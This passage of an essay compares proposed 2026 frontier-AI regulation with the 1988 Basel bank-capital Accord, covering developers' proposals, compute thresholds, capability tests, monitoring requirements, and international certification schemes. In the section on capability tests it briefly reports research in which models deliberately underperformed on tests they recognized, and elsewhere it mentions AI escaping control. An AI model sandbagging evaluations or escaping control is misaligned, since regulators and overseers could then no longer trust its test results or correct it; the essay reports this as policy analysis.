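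People outside this group were less enthusiastic. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, thought the agreement between the main developers was rare, but saw other forces still pushing for faster development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down, even though his chief scientist had signed the July letter. President Trump refused to slow AI, which matters more than Zuckerberg's doubts because a binding American rule would almost certainly need the president's support.

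David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, asked why the companies needed the government, since they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) if they did not want to. He compared demanding regulation in return for not building it to blackmail. This is a fair challenge to any company that could be more careful without giving up much. It is less convincing as a case for an agreement among all the companies, because competition law may prevent one and they can't yet check each other's work. Such an agreement would also leave out any developer that did not want to join.

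By November, Amodei no longer thought voluntary measures were enough. In a second essay he proposed five principles for a federal law and wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal for common standards. According to InfoCom's summary, these standards would let developers keep building more capable models without disadvantaging those who took more precautions. Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The Basel Accord had used almost the same argument for its second aim.

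### Looking for the Japanese banks

No AI developer closely resembles the Japanese banks of the 1980s, which had thin capital year after year, were gaining market share, and needed access to New York and London.

None of the leading American developers has been the most careful, or the least, for long. The most serious known incident happened at OpenAI, but Amodei admits to similar, though less severe, ones across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's 11-day stop had ended weeks before Anthropic's delay began. Each company could say at some point in the year that it was holding back out of caution while the other was not, but neither had the kind of lasting advantage that the American bankers complained about.

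Chinese developers come closer to being the rival that Americans fear. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead or letting authoritarian powers gain control of AI. He worries about being overtaken rather than about losing customers to a cheaper product. A bank that lost a loan to a Japanese competitor lost only that loan, but a country that believes falling behind in AI would be irreversible may want fewer rules at home rather than the same rules everywhere.

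Chinese companies are also part of the discussion of common rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), included contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. It calls for safety tests with comparable results and for ways to check over time whether developers keep their commitments. An American company that believes it competes on unequal terms would want this information about its Chinese rivals. However, the report does not commit the contributors' employers to anything, and it leaves out military AI, which may be what governments worry about most.

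The same report compares how well prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed, or for reporting incidents and near misses. Developers therefore face very different supervision from one country to another. But the report relies on public information and warns against reading its results as a ranking. More evidence would be needed to show that developers in the laxer countries were winning business because of the lighter supervision.

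Open-weight developers, some of them Chinese, publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and may come closest to the Japanese banks in how they could undercut competitors. A customer can run such a model on any suitable computer without paying for the developer's monitoring, and the developer can neither see how people use it nor take it back. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed outside evaluators but insisted that both open and closed models should be able to thrive. A common rule that required monitoring of every use would in effect ban open-weight models above a certain capability. Whether that would be fair depends on how dangerous the models are, because being unable to monitor them both lowers a developer's safety costs and reduces its control.

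Customers also care about the quality of a model, whereas a borrower gets the same money from any bank. This gives a leading developer some protection. If it is six months ahead of an equally fast rival that takes no precautions, a six-week delay reduces its lead to about four and a half months. If monitoring then makes all its work take 20% longer, it loses another month of its lead every six months, and the rival catches up in a little over two years. If the leader had been only one month ahead, the delay alone would have put it behind.

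A developer's lead over careless rivals therefore affects how strong its grievance is and determines how many safety precautions it can take without falling behind when there is no common rule. Anthropic's policy reflects this, since the company promises to delay only while its lead is significant.

### The charge that leaders want to burden others

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would hurt other companies more. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused them of asking to bend competition law so that they could dictate terms to everyone else, and called the result "a cartel by any other name". Jensen Huang of Nvidia accused AI developers of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to developers rushing to build bigger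 models.

Whether a rule burdens developers unequally depends partly on the kind of cost it imposes. The cost of written tests and audits does not automatically shrink with the company. If a law required tests and reports costing $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. If the law instead required monitoring that took 20% more computing power, the cost would grow with the size of the business. Bank capital requirements also grow with size, since the Accord required a large bank to have more capital than a small one with the same mix of loans.

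Anthropic replies that small developers should be exempt from much of this. In its policy, it asks whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses to avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for companies that are not at the frontier. Such an exemption would meet much of Gomez's objection if the law defined small developers sensibly. An exemption based on revenue alone would let a small company with a very capable model avoid the rules and undercut its rivals, which the rules were supposed to prevent.

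The exemption does not address the version of the charge that concerns rivals of similar size. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell its shares. A speed limit can preserve a lead. If one developer's models score 100 on some scale and improve by 10 points a year, a rival whose models score 90 and improve by 20 points a year will catch up in a year. A limit of 5 points a year for both would keep them 10 points apart. If the limit applied only to models above 100, the rival could nearly catch up before it had to slow down.

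OpenAI's support for slowing down is some evidence against this. Karpf thought that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI should have been suspicious of a rule that kept the companies in their current order. But OpenAI had just paused its own training, and a company that is already slowing down has less to lose from a limit that applies to everyone. American banks had become more willing to accept an international rule for the same reason.

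Existing laws also give the charge some support. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to such frameworks. Regulators had good reason to start from methods already tried, but this meant that the leading developers were already doing much of what the laws required. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices correspond to California's transparency law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. If so, these laws require little new from OpenAI except paperwork, and mostly affect developers that do less.

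Like the Accord's 8% minimum, a rule close to what the strongest developers already do can be worthwhile, because it stops the weakest from falling further behind. But a company's support for such a rule is weak evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

### Equal rules and strict rules

Nearly all of the 2026 proposals would apply to several developers at once, but they differ a good deal in how much they would require.

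| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would decide how strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing at first, while governments and researchers develop the tools for a slowdown | Left open |
| Hassabis | Have their models assessed by methods from a common standards body | The standards body, with federal agencies on national security |
| Altman, September | Meet consistent federal requirements, and develop shared standards in the meantime | Congress, and the companies until it acts |
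| Amodei, November | Assess risks before training and internal use, and submit to outside tests and audits | A regulator, with the power to ban a release |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Stay within a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove that their safeguards are adequate at each threshold | Society, in a way still to be settled |

Altman's word "consistent" could describe a lax law as well as a strict one. A federal law that replaced different state laws would make competition fairer and compliance cheaper, whether it raised or lowered the standard. The limit that he and Brockman later proposed is not fixed either, since they want it to rise as safety methods improve. They would base it largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss some improvements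 in reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

Amodei's November proposal is the more demanding of the two because it would let a regulator stop Anthropic from selling a finished model. A company that wanted only to be treated like its rivals would have no reason to offer the government that power, but it might do so if it expected to pass the tests more easily than they would. Anthropic, which is moving well over a hundred people to safety work, may expect that.

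How companies act while no rule binds their rivals is better evidence of how much safety they want. A developer that cared only about equality could match its least careful competitor today, without any new law. Anthropic moved some way toward this in February, when it gave up its pledge to pause, but moved away from it in November, when it paused. If its new shareholders come to think such delays help competitors, Anthropic will have more reason to ask for a common rule, but also more reason to accept a lenient one.

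## What a common AI standard would need

The Accord set a minimum capital ratio for every international bank, and the threat to close New York and London to their banks gave reluctant governments a reason to require it. A common AI standard would likewise need a way to tell whether developers comply and a reason for reluctant countries to join.

### What to measure

Bank supervisors argued for years about what counted as capital, but most of the figures were already in the banks' accounts. Since a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, an auditor can check these figures against each other. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that no such equation holds for the capability of an AI model. Governments would have to measure something else, such as the computing power a developer used to train the model, the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, or the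 safeguards around it.

Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialized chips. A developer also knows before training starts whether a rule based on it will apply. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives 10²⁴ arithmetical operations as an example of a threshold above which a developer would need a licence.

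A developer could stay below this threshold by splitting the work. If it does 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations in each of two companies' data centres, neither company sees a training run that needs a licence. Trager and colleagues would therefore require data centres to report which customers are training frontier models, so that a regulator could add up the parts. A developer could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, giving it some of the larger model's ability while using much less computing power.

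Computing-power thresholds go out of date even if nobody cheats. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After three years, a developer could stay just under the threshold while training a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing power. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to be adjusted for this reason, but each time a regulator lowers it, the newly covered developers have a reason to object.

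Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but their results depend on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain computer system each time it tries, a tester who allows one attempt will record a success rate of 10%, and a tester who allows ten will record 65%. A rule that requires stronger safeguards above 50% would apply to the model after the second test but not after the first. A developer could therefore avoid the safeguards by testing less thoroughly. Mehta also cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognized, so even an honest developer could get the wrong result.

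A rule about safeguards does the most for competitive equality because safeguards are what cost developers money. If every developer must monitor its most capable models whenever they use tools, the monitoring takes up roughly the same share of each developer's computing power. But a developer could install the monitoring and set its alarm to go off so rarely that nobody has to respond. Inspectors would therefore have to test whether the system works, perhaps by staging an attack, as well as confirm that it exists.

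The Accord's ratio compared a bank's protection with its risk by dividing its capital by its risk-weighted assets. AI has no common unit for risk and protection, but a regulator could still assess them in sequence. It could use computing power to decide which models to test, test results to decide which safeguards each model needs, and inspections to check whether those safeguards work. The leading developers' own frameworks already tie safeguards to capability in roughly this way.

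Competitors would get equal treatment only if they all took the same tests under the same conditions. A government that let its developers test less strictly would give them an advantage, just as a bank supervisor does by letting a bank delay reporting its losses. But the measure would not have to be very precise for governments to agree on it, since the supervisors who signed the Accord knew that its risk weights were crude.

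### Borrowing Basel's buffers

Mehta tries to build something closer to a bank's capital ratio. The proposal borrows from Basel III, and applies to the models that developers use inside their own companies for research and other work. These are often more capable than the models on sale, and few laws cover them. Its main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk,

$$\text{ECAR}=C\times A\times R$$

where *C* is the computing power that went into the model, *A* is how freely it can act by itself, and *R* is how many other systems and people it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level that any developer's model has reached. A model with *C* of 100, *A* of 0.5 and *R* of 0.4 scores 20. A higher score means more testing, more outside audits, tighter isolation from networks and slower deployment, in the way that riskier assets require a bank to have more capital.

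Because *A* is relative, a developer's score can fall when a rival does something dangerous. If another company builds a model twice as autonomous as any before it, the example model's *A* drops to 0.25 and its score to 10, although the model hasn't changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. The proposal would also tighten requirements for everyone when the industry advances quickly. That could offset the lower score, but a fixed scale would avoid the problem.

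A second measure adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for less if the expert works for the developer or has limited access to the model. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour from an expert who can only send the model questions counts for a fifth as much as an hour from one who can examine its internal workings. A developer could therefore replace 200 hours of thorough testing with 1,000 hours of superficial testing. Mehta would make this harder by giving less credit for hours that repeat earlier tests. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

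Mehta considers gaming the scheme's most important structural weakness and proposes a remedy modeled on Basel III's capital floor. AI developers would publish their own score alongside one from a standard table, and outside auditors could challenge the difference.

The proposal adapts six parts of Basel III altogether. Their effects on competition, which the last column sets out, vary a good deal.

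| Basel III | Mehta's version for AI | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and auditing for riskier models | Fair if everyone scores models in the same way |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important AI laboratories | Costs leaders more than followers |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when the whole industry speeds up | Slows all participants together |
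| Public disclosure | Publication of computing power, test results and incidents | Lets rivals check up on each other |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Small |
| Experts at the central bank | A government unit with its own AI experts | Makes it harder to comply only on paper |

Mehta treats competition as a danger, either because developers race each other or because countries with lax rules become "regulatory havens", but does not discuss the competitive grievance behind the 1988 Accord. The proposed remedies include an international baseline, a public record of each country's progress, and a link to export controls. These would make competition fairer, but the proposal begins as a voluntary pilot, and a developer with careless rivals would have no commercial reason to join.

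Mehta also considers the objection that such numbers could create false confidence, since they look like capital ratios but nobody can verify them in the same way. Mehta replies that a pilot would test the measures before anyone relied on them. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a government could hardly shut a foreign developer out of its market over a score that is still an estimate based on other estimates.

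### Access to markets, chips and cloud services

A Japanese bank in 1987 needed a licence to open a branch in New York, but an AI developer can sell to customers in a country without opening an office there, and anyone can download an open-weight model. A government can stop its own agencies and large companies from using a foreign model but would have trouble stopping everyone else.

Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. A developer that can't buy them may be able to rent them from a cloud service in another country, so controls have to cover data centres as well. On 16 November 2026 the American government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand,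 Indonesia and Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

The United States therefore has at least as much control over chips as it had over access to New York, but it does not use that control to support a safety standard. A Japanese bank could keep its access to New York by raising its capital ratio to the agreed minimum, whereas a Chinese developer can't get better chips by monitoring its models more closely, because the American government is trying to preserve a technological lead. President Trump has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale in China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, a condition unrelated to how safely anyone uses them.

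Suppose access to advanced chips is worth 10 to a Chinese developer, and it would lose 4 by following a common safety standard. It would accept the standard in exchange for the chips. If the United States would deny it the chips anyway, it would only lose by accepting. The United States would have to give up part of its lead to offer the chips, which is a much larger concession than letting Japanese banks count 45% of their unrealized gains on shares as capital.

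The offer may also lose its value. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If Chinese chips are eventually worth 7 to the developer and American chips are worth 10, access to American chips adds only 3, and the developer would no longer accept a standard that takes away 4.

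The threat is probably more useful against countries that want American chips and have no prospect of making their own. Developers could move there to escape a common standard, so these countries' participation would matter even if China stayed out.

### A scheme for certifying countries

Trager and colleagues designed a system that would tie trade to safety. Its twelve authors came mostly from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. The scheme works like this:

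1. Each country sets up a regulator that licenses frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre may not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
2. A group of countries creates an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with the national regulators.
3. The organization examines whether each country has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the country. It doesn't certify individual companies.
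4. Certified countries ban the import of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into them at any point in the supply chain.
5. Certified countries can also refuse to export chips and other ingredients of AI to uncertified ones.
6. In the stronger version, a country must adopt these trade bans to keep its own certificate.

The last step makes the threat of exclusion more credible, because a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own access to certified markets. Without that step, a government might prefer to keep trading and leave others to enforce the ban.

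Whether a country joins depends on how much its developers earn in certified countries, because they lose that income if their country stays outside. Suppose its developers earn 100 a year worldwide, and the standard would cost them 20. If 30 of the 100 comes from certified countries, they keep 70 if their country stays outside and 80 if it joins, so their government has a good reason to join. If only 15 comes from certified countries, they keep 85 if their country stays outside. The break-even point is 20, or lower if staying outside also means losing access to chips.

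Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may collapse if a large market leaves. If the 30 comes from two markets worth 15 each and one of them leaves, other countries no longer gain by staying. They still think a small group could start the scheme and admit others later, much as Britain and the United States did in 1987. The group would need large markets or control over chips.

Civil aviation already has a similar system. The US aviation authority checks whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. But countries may be more willing to attach trade penalties to rules they already intend to follow, so the penalties may not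 explain all of the difference.

Customs officers can tell which country an airliner comes from, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write the software for a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to certified timber, which sellers track from the forest to the shop, and mention techniques for marking digital files. But a programmer can remove the mark from a model's code by retyping or editing it. The import ban would probably work best against AI services that large companies buy openly. The export ban has fewer loopholes because it covers chips.

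The scheme certifies countries and leaves governments to inspect their own leading developers, so that an international inspector doesn't learn the developers' secrets. The Accord relied on national supervisors too, but unlike the Basel Committee, the new organization could punish a lenient country by withdrawing its certificate. It would also inspect companies directly in countries that asked it to, which Trager and colleagues expect to create "a more level playing field". They argue for the scheme mainly for safety reasons, though competitive equality is also a benefit.

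They hoped countries could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but more than three years later, no such organization exists.

### Who could agree on a standard

The supervisors on the Basel Committee had met regularly for more than a decade before the Accord, and most of them could order their banks to comply with what they agreed. The government bodies that test AI models have the expertise but often lack that authority. Mehta notes that the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot enforce a standard or make developers report incidents. In 2025 the government redirected it from safety in general towards standards, innovation and a narrower set of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute. The European Union has gone further and legally requires developers of the most capable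 general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents.

An agreement among these bodies on how to test models would be valuable because equal treatment depends on it. But like the Basel Committee's old scheme with six tiers of capital, it might not require anyone to change anything.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

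Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the agreement imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have their board committees meet by then.

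The White House agreement gives the six companies similar procedures but does not make them equally careful. The bank regulators of 1988 at least agreed on a formula, whereas this agreement, as Kumari explains in *US AI accord*, does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one hired an auditor who spent months trying to break its safeguards and the other hired one who read its documents for a week.

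Auditors could become the next group to complain about unfair competition. If one charges $5 million for a thorough audit and another $500,000 for a superficial one, a company that only needs some kind of audit will be tempted to choose the cheaper one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor asks for rules to protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. He has an interest in such rules, as American bankers had in the Accord, but his argument may still be sound. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and a minimum standard for audits would be a sensible start.

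The text also leaves open the possibility that the promises will become law "over time". In June the administration ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, and a new Super Intelligence Force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of 4 October, or by about the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In 1983 Congress forced a stricter rule on reluctant American banks. AI companies, by contrast, have asked for a binding rule, but their government has so far preferred self-policing.

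A purely American standard would leave out China, which matters far more to AI than it did to banking when the Accord was written. (China joined the Basel Committee in 2009.) The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI in September, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

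According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese summary of the talks also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of this sets a common minimum standard for developers. The dialogue is closer to the Basel Committee's early talks, which made the later negotiations easier. If American and Chinese testers learned to get the same result from the same model, negotiators of a later agreement would have one fewer problem to solve.

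### Where AI differs from banking

Many officials think AI could decide a war, whereas governments never thought that about a bank's market share. Bessent described America's lead in AI as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with this view may refuse a rule that slows its own developers, even if the rule slows everyone else's too. Trager and colleagues answer that civilian AI can have its own rules, while military agreements would take longer. They reason that private companies do most frontier development and that the serious risks will probably appear in civilian AI first.

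The distinction is hard to maintain when an army can use the same model as an insurance company. A government could also exempt a favoured developer by bringing its work under military control. A better reply is that an equal delay doesn't have to change who is ahead. If American developers lead by six months and both sides pause for two, the lead is still six months when work resumes. But if the Chinese developers secretly carry on, the lead falls to four months, so the reply depends on how well each side can check that the other has paused. The promise about military decisions shows that the two governments can agree on limits, but it doesn't weaken either's position in the race.

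A second difference is that one careless developer might harm everyone. When a bank fails, the central bank can lend to the others to stop the panic from spreading. Mehta points out that nobody could do the equivalent for an AI system that had escaped control. An agreement that most developers obey might therefore seem almost worthless.

A partial agreement can be well worth having, but its benefit depends on how the developers outside it respond. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 18%. If 19 of them join an agreement that reduces their risk to 0.1% each, and the last one carries on as before, the total falls to about 3%. But if the last developer takes advantage of the others' caution to race ahead and its own risk rises to 10%, the total is about 12%, and most of the benefit is lost.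 The developers' risks may also be connected, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

A bank that falls below the minimum capital requirement can comply again by raising capital or stopping lending, but a developer that publishes a dangerous open-weight model can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. The best a standard can do is require tests before publication and licences before training. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, which a regulator can find. These requirements wouldn't help with models that are already public or stop a thief from publishing a stolen one, so the standard would also have to include protection against theft.

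The Accord also took almost nine years, from Volcker's proposal in March 1984 to the full requirement at the end of 1992, while AI developers release new models every few months. But most of those years were spent waiting for somebody to press the issue and giving banks time to raise capital. Britain and the United States negotiated their agreement in a few months, and the twelve countries finished theirs 18 months later. AI developers may not need a long transition. OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring in August 2026, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

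Keeping the standard up to date would be harder than adopting it. Banks found ways around the risk weights within a few years, and Basel II did not appear until 2004. Mehta proposes reviewing AI requirements at least once a year, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Governments could agree in advance to let a technical committee change the tests and thresholds, and keep the more political decisions for themselves. Developers would then be less certain about what they must do, but a fixed rule might be obsolete before it took effect.

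The last difference is who makes the agreement. In 1988, bank supervisors agreed that banks should hold more capital, rather than banks agreeing this among themselves. AI developers that agree to delay their models may break competition law, and the president's signature on a voluntary document doesn't change that. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

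Developers can reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on how to test models and report incidents, and leaving each company to decide what to release and when. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even if it would hurt other companies. But neither approach would bind a rival that refuses to slow down. Developers need a government to set the standard for that, as the bankers did, but the American government wants developers to set it themselves.
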